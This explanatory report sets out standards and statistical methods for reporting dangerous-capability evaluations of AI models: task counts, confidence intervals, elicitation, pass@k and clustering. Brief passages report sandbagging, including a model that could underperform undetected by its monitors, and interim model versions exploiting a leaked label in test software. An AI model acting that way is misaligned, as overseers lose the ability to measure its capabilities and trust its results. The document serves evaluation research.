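# Reporting Standards for Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI Models

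## What a dangerous-capability report must tell its reader

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical and biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. For example, the model might have to find the mistake in a virology protocol or turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Other evaluations need people. In a human uplift study, participants attempt a hard task with and without the model's help. In red-teaming, specialists search more freely for harmful things the model will do.

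Developers publish the results in a model report (which some call a model card or system card), usually when they release the model. Outsiders can judge how far to believe the results only if the report includes the right details. Several groups have tried to write down what makes such reports and tests trustworthy. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, a general format for describing a trained model and its test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes STREAM, a reporting standard that lists the details a report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. Anka Reuel and colleagues published BetterBench, a set of criteria for judging the quality of a benchmark, in 2024.

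### From the test to the decision

A developer's own staff run many of the tests, and outside evaluators run others. The outsiders include government institutes and specialist groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. For the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. A reader needs to know who ran the tests and what access, information and time they had, because a team that spent three days typing questions into a chat window could easily miss what a team able to retrain the model would find.

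The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability it has named in advance as calling for extra precautions. Under the rule described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a developer may go ahead if the model's capabilities are below the threshold or if adequate safeguards are in place. Under Amazon's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, the testing team reports any result above the threshold to senior executives and lawyers. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and reviews the tests of them as part of a "go/no-go decision".

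GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, crossed a threshold of this kind. Before the release, OpenAI published its definition of "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra qualifies. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and with monitoring of the model's behaviour whenever it uses tools.

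A finding that a capability is absent can also settle a decision. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and that it posed no more risk in this area than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. It therefore gave Opus 5 the same tier of protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

Developers' thresholds describe real-world capabilities, such as "novel strategies for cyberattacks", but a benchmark yields a percentage. Somebody has to judge what that percentage implies about the threshold, and an outsider can check the judgment only if the report gives a fair amount of detail.

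### One score and its missing facts

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a laboratory-troubleshooting benchmark and reports that "the model scored 40%, below our threshold of 60%". The developer concludes that the model cannot give expert help in a laboratory and releases it without extra safeguards. The 60% is a rule-out threshold, a score below which the developer concludes that a model lacks the capability of concern.

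The most basic missing fact is the number of tasks. A task is one question or problem, and 40% could mean 4 tasks out of 10 or 200 out of 500. A model that would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run will, by chance, solve four or fewer out of ten about one time in six. A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. It is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, commonly 95%. For 4 out of 10, the 95% interval is roughly 17% to 69%, so the data do not rule out a true score above the threshold. For 200 out of 500, it is roughly 36% to 44%. Both ranges assume that the tasks are independent. If the developer used only part of a longer test, the reader also needs to know how it chose that part, because choosing unusually hard tasks would lower the score.

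A report must also tell its reader how often the model tried. An attempt is one try at one task, and a run is one pass through the whole set. The 40% could be the result of a single run, the average of ten runs, or the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts, which are all different quantities. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues invented to show good reporting, a model averages 47.3% across its runs and reaches 68.8% in its best one.

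"The model" can also refer to any of several versions. Developers test early snapshots, near-final versions, the released version with its safeguards on, and "helpful-only" versions adapted to refuse less. A helpful-only version can score lower than another version even though it refuses less. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, OpenAI reported 0.40 for Astra and 0.35 for a helpful-only version. McCaslin and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the report on o1, an older OpenAI model, and suggested that the extra training to reduce refusals may damage performance. A developer that tests one version therefore cannot assume that it has tested the more capable one.

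Refusals can lower a score substantially. On TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Astra declined about a quarter of the questions, if OpenAI's adjustment excludes those the model declined, as SecureBio's does in the same system card. Both scores exceeded OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%. If the threshold had been 60%, a developer could have claimed to rule out the capability by publishing only the lower score.

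The invented result also lacks any description of elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, software, fine-tuning and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. In this example, the same model's average rises from 47.3% to 52.6% when the evaluators add scaffolding, which is software around the model that helps it work through a task. It reaches 63.7% when they also raise the computing limit and take the best of five answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the general point that a capability claim without elicitation details is really a claim about a testing configuration.

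An easier question format can hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which built the test, required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

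McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer could justify a 60% threshold. Their imaginary developer found that science undergraduates score 60%, argued that the multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work, and registered the threshold with an outside party before testing. A score below 60% then counts as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it and calls for more tests.

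Developers often set thresholds with limited evidence. OpenAI based its 36.4% threshold on measured human performance, using the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. But its thresholds of 0.60 for the protein-function test and 0.75 for a test on how coronaviruses enter cells came from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI called this approach preliminary and said that setting the thresholds was difficult. That candour is useful because readers who know where a threshold came from can give a near miss the weight it deserves. If they also know that the developer fixed the threshold in advance, they need not worry that it was chosen to fit the score.

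### Why a negative result needs more detail than a positive one

If a model produces an attack on a piece of software and someone verifies that the attack works, then the model can produce such attacks, even if its ninety-nine earlier attempts failed. Those failures would matter to an estimate of how reliable the model is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a demonstrated success as a lower bound on what the system can do.

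Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated because Astra's training data probably included old flaws of this kind. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but broke in using a different published flaw it recalled. The break-in was real, but it is weaker evidence that Astra can exploit unpublished flaws. OpenAI therefore built a second test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

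A failure has many possible explanations, and a score alone does not distinguish between them. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have had too few attempts, poor tools or a clumsy prompt, or it may have refused. It may even have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could sandbag without being detected by them.

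Weak elicitation is the best-documented reason an evaluation can understate a model's capability. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory error, in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. A developer that ruled out dangerous capability for scores below 60% would have wrongly cleared the model based on the first result.

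Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a system can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has drawn out its full ability. If that held without exception, no rule-out threshold would be legitimate. But they concede that where the worry is human misuse, as with weapons and hacking, evaluators only need to find whatever an attacker could get out of the model, so in principle it is enough to be better at elicitation than the attacker. They doubt that current evaluations manage this, and the concession does not cover a system that acts on its own with abilities nobody has drawn out. McCaslin and colleagues also allow a very easy test to support a rule-out, because a model that does badly on simple questions is unlikely to manage the hard ones.

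Both routes require detailed reporting. To argue that its testers outdid a plausible attacker, a developer has to describe what the testers did, with which tools and for how long. To argue from an easy test, it has to show that the test was easy, for instance by giving sample questions and novices' scores. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks, goes further by having the developer give independent reviewers a written account of its elicitation, with transcripts of individual runs.

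Negative results also become less reliable over time, because a score below a threshold reflects the methods used when the model was tested. Users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), attackers can retrain it much as the evaluators could.

### Complete reports, good tests and safe models

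Readers of a dangerous-capability report can easily confuse at least three questions: whether the report is complete, whether the test is good, and whether the model is safe. The answers can differ, so a thorough report does not show that the model is safe.

A report can be complete even if the test it describes is flawed. OpenAI's system card describes a protein-binding evaluation in which the model sees five candidate molecules, exactly one of which binds to the target. The test was meant to hide from the model that there was only one. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the flaw and retired the test, so readers know not to rely on Astra's score of 0.0%. A developer can also run an excellent test but report it poorly by publishing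 only one number from it.

Even a good test does not settle whether a model is safe. Even if OpenAI's evidence of Astra's hacking ability is sound, the risk still depends on who can use the model and how well the safeguards hold. A model can also pass every test its developer ran and be dangerous in a way nobody tested. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers only reporting, so a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to find the flaws.

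A public report should not disclose everything, because some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers withhold these details from the public, show them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement, called an attestation, in the report.

A declared adoption, which is a developer's own statement that it follows a named standard, is much weaker evidence. Evaluators make such statements too. SecureBio says that it has adopted AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments that it helped to write, and describes how it meets particular requirements, which a reader can check. If a developer only announces that it follows a standard, a reader who sees "40%, below our threshold of 60%" still doesn't know the number of tasks.

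## Numbers of tasks and attempts, and the uncertainty they leave

Readers need more than the total number of answers to judge how reliable a score is. A developer that collected 480 answers may have set the model 480 tasks once each, 48 tasks ten times each, or 10 tasks 48 times each. Any of these designs could produce a score of 40%, but they justify very different amounts of confidence in it. Extra tasks show how the model performs across more of the subject, while extra attempts show only how consistent it is on the tasks the developer has already chosen.

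### Luck in the tasks and luck in the answers

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, calculates how the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task each affect the uncertainty of a score. He treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks. Each task in the pool has a success rate p, the share of attempts the model would get right if it kept trying forever. For example, p might be 0.9 for one task and 0.2 for another. The variance of p across the pool is the between-task variance, B.

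On a single attempt the model either succeeds or fails, and the result scatters around p with a variance of p(1 − p). The average of that scatter over the pool is the within-task variance, W. If the model tries a task K times, averaging the attempts divides the scatter by K, so the average scores on different tasks vary by B + W/K. Averaging over n independent tasks then divides everything by n:

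variance of the mean score = B/n + W/(nK)

K appears only in the second term, so no number of added attempts will change the first. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

In one of Miller's examples the success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes B equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. A second attempt at every task cuts the variance by a third, and four attempts halve it, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. With the same B and W, the three ways of collecting 480 answers give these intervals:

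| Design | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 48 attempts each | score ± 18.3 points |
| 48 tasks, 10 attempts each | score ± 8.9 points |
| 480 tasks, 1 attempt each | score ± 4.5 points |

Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. Doing so with the 48-task design would give ± 4.5 points, about half the correct figure.

The relative sizes of B and W differ from test to test. NIST's *New Report* (2026), in which the US standards agency announced a statistical study of 22 models, compares two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models' results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, but some questions were much harder than others. On a logic test, results varied more between attempts at the same question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. Repeated attempts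 would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the logic score more than in the word-problem score.

A developer could also make its runs agree by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness is in its answers. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the normal temperature. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Ten runs would be identical and look precise, but the score would be as uncertain as one from a single run at the normal temperature. For questions with one-word answers, Miller recommends recording the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes W and leaves B unchanged.

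### An interval from repeated runs

In one of STREAM's sample passages, McCaslin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5% for the invented model that averages 47.3%, and state that the statistics come from "10 independent full-benchmark runs". In another, they give a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If this is the spread of the ten run scores, the standard error is 8.2 divided by the square root of 10, or 2.6 points, and the 95% interval extends about 5 points either side of the mean, from 42.2% to 52.4%. The printed interval is almost the same, so it presumably describes the spread between runs.

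But each run covers the same questions, so the spread between runs shows how much the model's answers vary, not how the score would change with different questions. The NIST study *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. A reader who cares only about benchmark accuracy can drop B/n from the formula, because the questions are fixed, and an interval of ± 5 points is then reasonable.

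A reader needs the number of questions to judge the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. Another of STREAM's sample passages describes a test with 48. When every answer is simply right or wrong, B and W add up to the overall score times one minus the score, which here is 0.473 × 0.527, or about 0.25. If the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, all of that variance is B, and the choice of questions alone creates a margin of 14 points on either side of the score. If every question is close to a coin-flip for the model, nearly all of the variance is W, and the choice of questions adds almost nothing to the margin. Most tests fall between these extremes, and evenly spread success rates would give a margin of about 8 points. A reader cannot work out where this test falls without results for each question, or at least an estimate of B.

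The difference could change the developer's decision. In STREAM's example, the rule-out threshold is 60%. The top of the printed interval is well below that, but an interval of ± 14 points would reach 61%.

The invented 8.2-point spread is also a little larger than it should be. Even if all 48 questions were coin flips, repeated runs would have a standard deviation of only about 7.2 points. Unequal question weights could explain the excess. So could chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. But McCaslin and colleagues mention that the best run used a differently framed prompt. If the runs used different prompts, the interval combines the effect of prompting with the model's ordinary variation between runs.

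A table in the same document gives the same mean and interval for five runs. With a standard deviation of 8.2 points, five runs would give an interval of about ± 7 points instead of ± 5. The two passages agree only if the standard deviation of the five runs was about 5.9 points. The mismatch is harmless in invented text, but in a real report it would leave readers unsure how the developer had calculated the interval.

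A developer that uses a test score to rule out a capability is relying on the questions to represent others that were not on the test, so it is claiming more than the score itself. On a leaderboard, a developer could fairly say that it claims only the score. That position is also more defensible when the threshold is a human score on the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores, which cancels some of the luck in which questions were chosen.

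Even generalized accuracy assumes too much about most dangerous-capability tests, because it treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, when experts actually write them about topics they consider important. The wider interval accounts for chance in which similar questions are drawn, but not for the difference between answering questions about laboratory work and doing the work.

### Ten attempts at one network

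In the extreme case, a test has only one task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published results from one such test in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

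Mythos Preview's six successes to GPT-5.5's three are only weak evidence that it is more capable. The exact binomial 95% confidence intervals for their success rates overlap widely, running from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable models would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37).

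The results also do not show that the models are equal. If their true success rates were 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need roughly 40 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI published the raw counts, so readers can do this calculation.

All of these figures concern a single network, so n is 1 and the data contain no information about B. A hundred attempts at "The Last Ones" would narrow Mythos Preview's interval to about 10 points either side, but would not show how likely it is to complete another network. The same version of the model completed AISI's only other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI leaves both networks out of its estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing because it has only two. It bases those estimates on a larger set of shorter tasks, but at the top end they rely on only six tasks that would each take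 an expert eight hours or more.

### Tasks that resemble one another

The formula divides by n on the assumption that the tasks are independent draws. Many tests break that assumption because they include several questions about the same passage, protocol or piece of software. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of those questions wrong.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists already use. The analyst takes every pair of tasks from the same group and multiplies the first task's difference from the mean score by the second's. These products are mostly positive if the tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together. The analyst then sums the products, divides by n² and adds the result to the ordinary variance to get the clustered variance.

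Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error on DROP was three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice the ordinary one on a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages, and 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

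Effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of tasks. It is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between groups. The grouping has no effect if ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single task if ρ is 1. The 48 questions in STREAM's example have an average of six steps each, so a careless developer might claim 288 results. If ρ were 0.5, which is only a guess, these would count as about 82 independent results. By the same reasoning, DROP's 9,622 questions count as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

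Repeated attempts are an extreme case of resemblance within a group, because all the attempts in a group are at the same task. In Miller's example with evenly spread success rates, ρ is 1/3, so the 480 answers from 48 tasks give as much precision as 480 divided by 4, or 120, tasks attempted once. The variance formula gives exactly the same result.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula against real results, including some from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two of the projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The simple formula gives 23 or 24 because it doesn't account for the limited numbers of projects and tasks.

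The loss was much worse on school mathematics problems. Qiu compared 100 problems from 100 different templates with 100 variations on ten templates. The standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 points with 100 templates to 9.2 with ten. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates did not widen, so those labelled 95% contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Clustered methods are also unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tried the cluster bootstrap, which recalculates the score many times from random resamples of whole groups. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With 40 programming tasks from two projects, the figure was 53%, and with one project it was zero, because resampling a single group always returns the same group. This problem affects cyber evaluations such as ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%. ExploitBench covers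 a single JavaScript engine, so its results alone cannot show how the score would vary across other software.

Qiu suggests estimating ρ from other models' results on a wider set of tasks. For SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. This method works only when earlier evaluators have published results for each task, which is a good reason for developers to publish theirs when the tasks are not hazardous.

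Reported error bars generally seem to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct confidence interval is twice as wide as the reported one.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Developers often argue that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. If both models took the same test, the analyst can subtract one score from the other on each task and calculate the standard error of those differences. This is a paired comparison. It is usually more precise than comparing two averages, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other and its difficulty cancels out:

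variance of the difference = (variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores − 2 × their covariance) / n

In this formula, A and B are the two models, and the variances are those of their scores on individual tasks. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller reports a reduction of only one third in a worked example, but this is an arithmetic error, since the example's inputs give a reduction of one half.

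A paired comparison can also reverse the conclusion that raw scores suggest. Miller gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon scores higher on the third by 2.5 points. Only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from chance. The test it won has 5,000 questions. Of the two that Dreadnought won, one has 164 questions and the other has 2,500, made up of 250 questions in ten languages.

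An outsider who has only the two models' average scores must use the less precise, unpaired method. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the average difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores, which they can do without revealing any questions.

Even with pairing, a small test can detect only large differences. With the slip corrected, Miller's example needs about 730 independent questions, not the printed 969, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, even if a model's answers to a question never vary. When the answers do vary, a test with 198 questions and one attempt at each could reliably detect only differences of about 12.9 points or more. Ten attempts at each question lower this to about 6.8. The same formula gives about 14 points for 48 questions with ten attempts each. A developer that finds "no significant difference" on such a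 test has not shown that the new model is no more capable. To do so, it would have to state in advance the largest difference it considers harmless and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. The drift study that cites Messing does this.

### When the test is too small for the usual formula

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that specialised tests are often too small to rely on the theorem. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly.

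The usual interval can also be absurd. With ten attempts, it extends below 0% or above 100% whenever the model succeeds fewer than three times or more than seven, and it shrinks to nothing if the model never succeeds, a case that needs its own treatment. These are the 95% intervals that four methods give for AISI's two results and for an imaginary third:

| Method | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
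| Usual (normal approximation) | 30–90% | 2–58% | −9–29% |
| Wilson | 31–83% | 11–60% | 2–40% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 26–88% | 7–65% | 0.3–45% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 31–83% | 11–61% | 2–41% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal approximation, or the Bayesian interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is wider than necessary. For ruling out a capability, an interval that is too wide is arguably better than one that is too narrow.

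A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which specifies how plausible each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally plausible. The analysis produces a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, given the prior and the results. Applied to AISI's results with uniform priors, the method gives a probability of about 90% that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at "The Last Ones".

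That sounds much stronger than a p-value of 0.37, although the data are the same. Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, and its p-value counts unlikely results in either direction. The p-value is also the chance of seeing such a gap if the models were equal, not the chance that they are equal. Both figures are legitimate, but a report that gave either one without naming the method would mislead some readers.

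When Bowyer and colleagues reran their simulations with success rates that did not match the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. This result addresses the criticism that the prior in Bayesian methods is arbitrary. They also accept that the usual formula is fine when its assumptions hold, and they decline to name a minimum number of tasks. For middling scores on tests of moderate size, the choice of method makes little difference. At 47.3% on 48 questions attempted once each, the usual and Wilson intervals differ by less than a point at either end. It matters far more whether the developer's interval accounts for the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

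The choice of method matters more when tasks fall into groups. In the simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had accurate intervals at every sample size. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software built by AISI researchers to fit hierarchical models, in which attempts belong to tasks, tasks to subjects, and subjects to a whole test. The software estimates all the levels together, so the estimate for a subject with few results also uses results from the others. Luettgau and colleagues say that this keeps the estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points, which matters when one attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars.

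One example shows how the number of tasks in each subject can distort an overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, solved 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks. A plain average over all tasks is about 78%, mostly because the test has more reasoning tasks. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two subjects' scores, and its interval is wide enough to include both.

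A hierarchical model uses results from related areas to estimate each score, which pulls unusual results towards the rest. This is a drawback for safety claims. If an AI model were mediocre at most of biology but exceptional at one hazardous part of it, a hierarchical model with little data could understate the AI model's ability in that part. A developer that uses a hierarchical model should also publish the score calculated from each area alone.

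Luettgau and colleagues also propose that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies wholly inside the other's. That rule seems unsafe for small tests. A model that solves 5 of 10 tasks has a credible interval of about 23% to 77%, which contains the interval of 57% to 63% for a model that solves 600 of 1,000. Under the rule, the two perform equivalently, but the first model might be far weaker or far stronger than the second.

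Luettgau and colleagues argue more persuasively that decisions about thresholds should depend on where the whole interval lies, not just on the score. If a developer treats any score above 25% as a cause for concern and compares only the score with that threshold, it will call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%, which few people would do.

A NIST study recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty together with each AI model's ability. In NIST's comparisons, these methods gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They require more assumptions about the data, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose, but they offer some ways to check those assumptions and can expose faulty questions.

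*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a simpler Bayesian method for repeated attempts, in which the evaluator keeps sampling answers until the credible interval is as narrow as planned. This suits a fixed benchmark, but claims about other tasks have the same limit as before, because extra attempts don't reduce B/n.

### The words an error bar needs

A reader can interpret an error bar if the report gives the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the source of variation the bar covers, the method used to calculate it and the confidence level. STREAM requires only some of these. If tasks come in groups, Miller would also report the number of groups.

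A report can state the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the uncertainty in two sentences. For STREAM's invented result, they might read: "The model averaged 47.3% on 48 questions, with ten attempts at each. The 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5% is a normal approximation from the spread of the ten run scores, and covers variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions." For AISI's network, one sentence is enough: "The model completed this one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts (95% Clopper–Pearson interval 26% to 88%, for repeated attempts at this network only)."

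Two charts in the same AISI article show why the label on a shaded band should give its source and method. In the first, the inner and outer bands cover the central 50% and 95% of results from a bootstrap that resamples both tasks and runs. In the second, which shows progress through "The Last Ones", the band runs from the worst attempt to the best. More data would tend to narrow the first kind of band, but extra attempts can only widen the second or leave it unchanged. AISI labels both, so a careful reader can tell them apart.

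## Best scores, discarded attempts and results with no successes

When a model attempts the same task several times, the developer has to decide how to combine the results. On AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5, but both models score 100% if a single success in ten attempts counts as solving the task. The developer also has to decide which attempts count and what to conclude if none succeeds.

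### From one attempt to many

The mean success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks. A maximum score is the best result from several runs, or the best single answer. In best-of-N, the evaluator collects N answers to each task, selects one and scores only that. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, also averaged over the tasks.

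If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in a hundred. A best score reported without the number of attempts, such as a statement that the model "solved the task", could come from a model that succeeds almost every time or from one that fails nineteen times out of twenty.

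Readers can't apply this formula to the average score on a whole test, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems. The paper shows three problems on which Codex had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, an average of 36%. If Codex had a 36% chance on every problem, it would solve about 99% of them within ten attempts at each. With the real rates, its chances of solving the three problems within ten attempts are about 100%, 84% and 5%, an average of 63%. On the full set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

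An evaluator who makes exactly k attempts at a task learns only whether at least one succeeded, which gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore made more attempts than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100). If c of n attempts succeed, their estimate for the task is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. If one of ten attempts succeeds, half of the possible sets of five include it, so pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also warns against using n for the number of test cases that one program has to pass. A program that passes nine of its ten test cases counts as one attempt.

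The attempts also need to differ from one another. A small version of Codex did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt and at 0.8 when it had a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the answers more varied. A developer that measures pass@100 at a temperature tuned for single attempts will understate what a persistent user could get.

### Picking out the best answer

A best-of-N score depends on how the evaluator selects the answer. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When Chen and colleagues generated a hundred answers per problem and selected the one the model had given the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. When they instead selected an answer that passed the tests used for scoring, the score was 77.5%, which is the same as pass@100.

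Some attackers could pick out a successful attempt almost as well as the scorer. Someone with a hundred candidate attacks on a piece of software can run them all against a private copy and keep the one that works, so pass@100 is a reasonable measure of that threat. A novice with a hundred laboratory protocols has no such check and would have to try them at the bench. A better measure there is probably the mean success rate, or a best-of-N score in which the selection uses only what a novice would know.

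McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report maximum scores alongside means, mainly because a single dangerous answer about chemical or biological weapons could do serious harm even if the average answer is harmless. They add that the maximum may be an early sign of what the model could do with better scaffolding.

This is a good reason to examine the most dangerous answer, but a weaker one to rely on the highest-scoring run, because the highest score tends to rise by chance as the number of runs grows. Suppose run scores follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation in STREAM's invented example, 47.3% and 8.2 points. The best of five runs would then average about 57%, the best of ten about 60% and the best of a hundred about 68%. A developer that compared its best run with a threshold of 60% could cross it just by doing more runs.

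McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit the number of runs when they report best-of-N results, because they say N already implies it. That seems to be a mistake, because N is only the number of answers from which each selected answer is chosen. Their hypothetical example gives a best-of-5 result with a mean of 63.7% and a maximum of 81.9%, so the developer presumably repeated the whole procedure, but readers can't tell how many times.

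### When the model never succeeds

If a model fails every attempt, the usual confidence interval has no width, so it is more useful to work out the highest success rate that could plausibly have produced so many failures. With a true success rate of p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

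Medical researchers have long used this bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication approximate the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of cases, but only when n is more than 30.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
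| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

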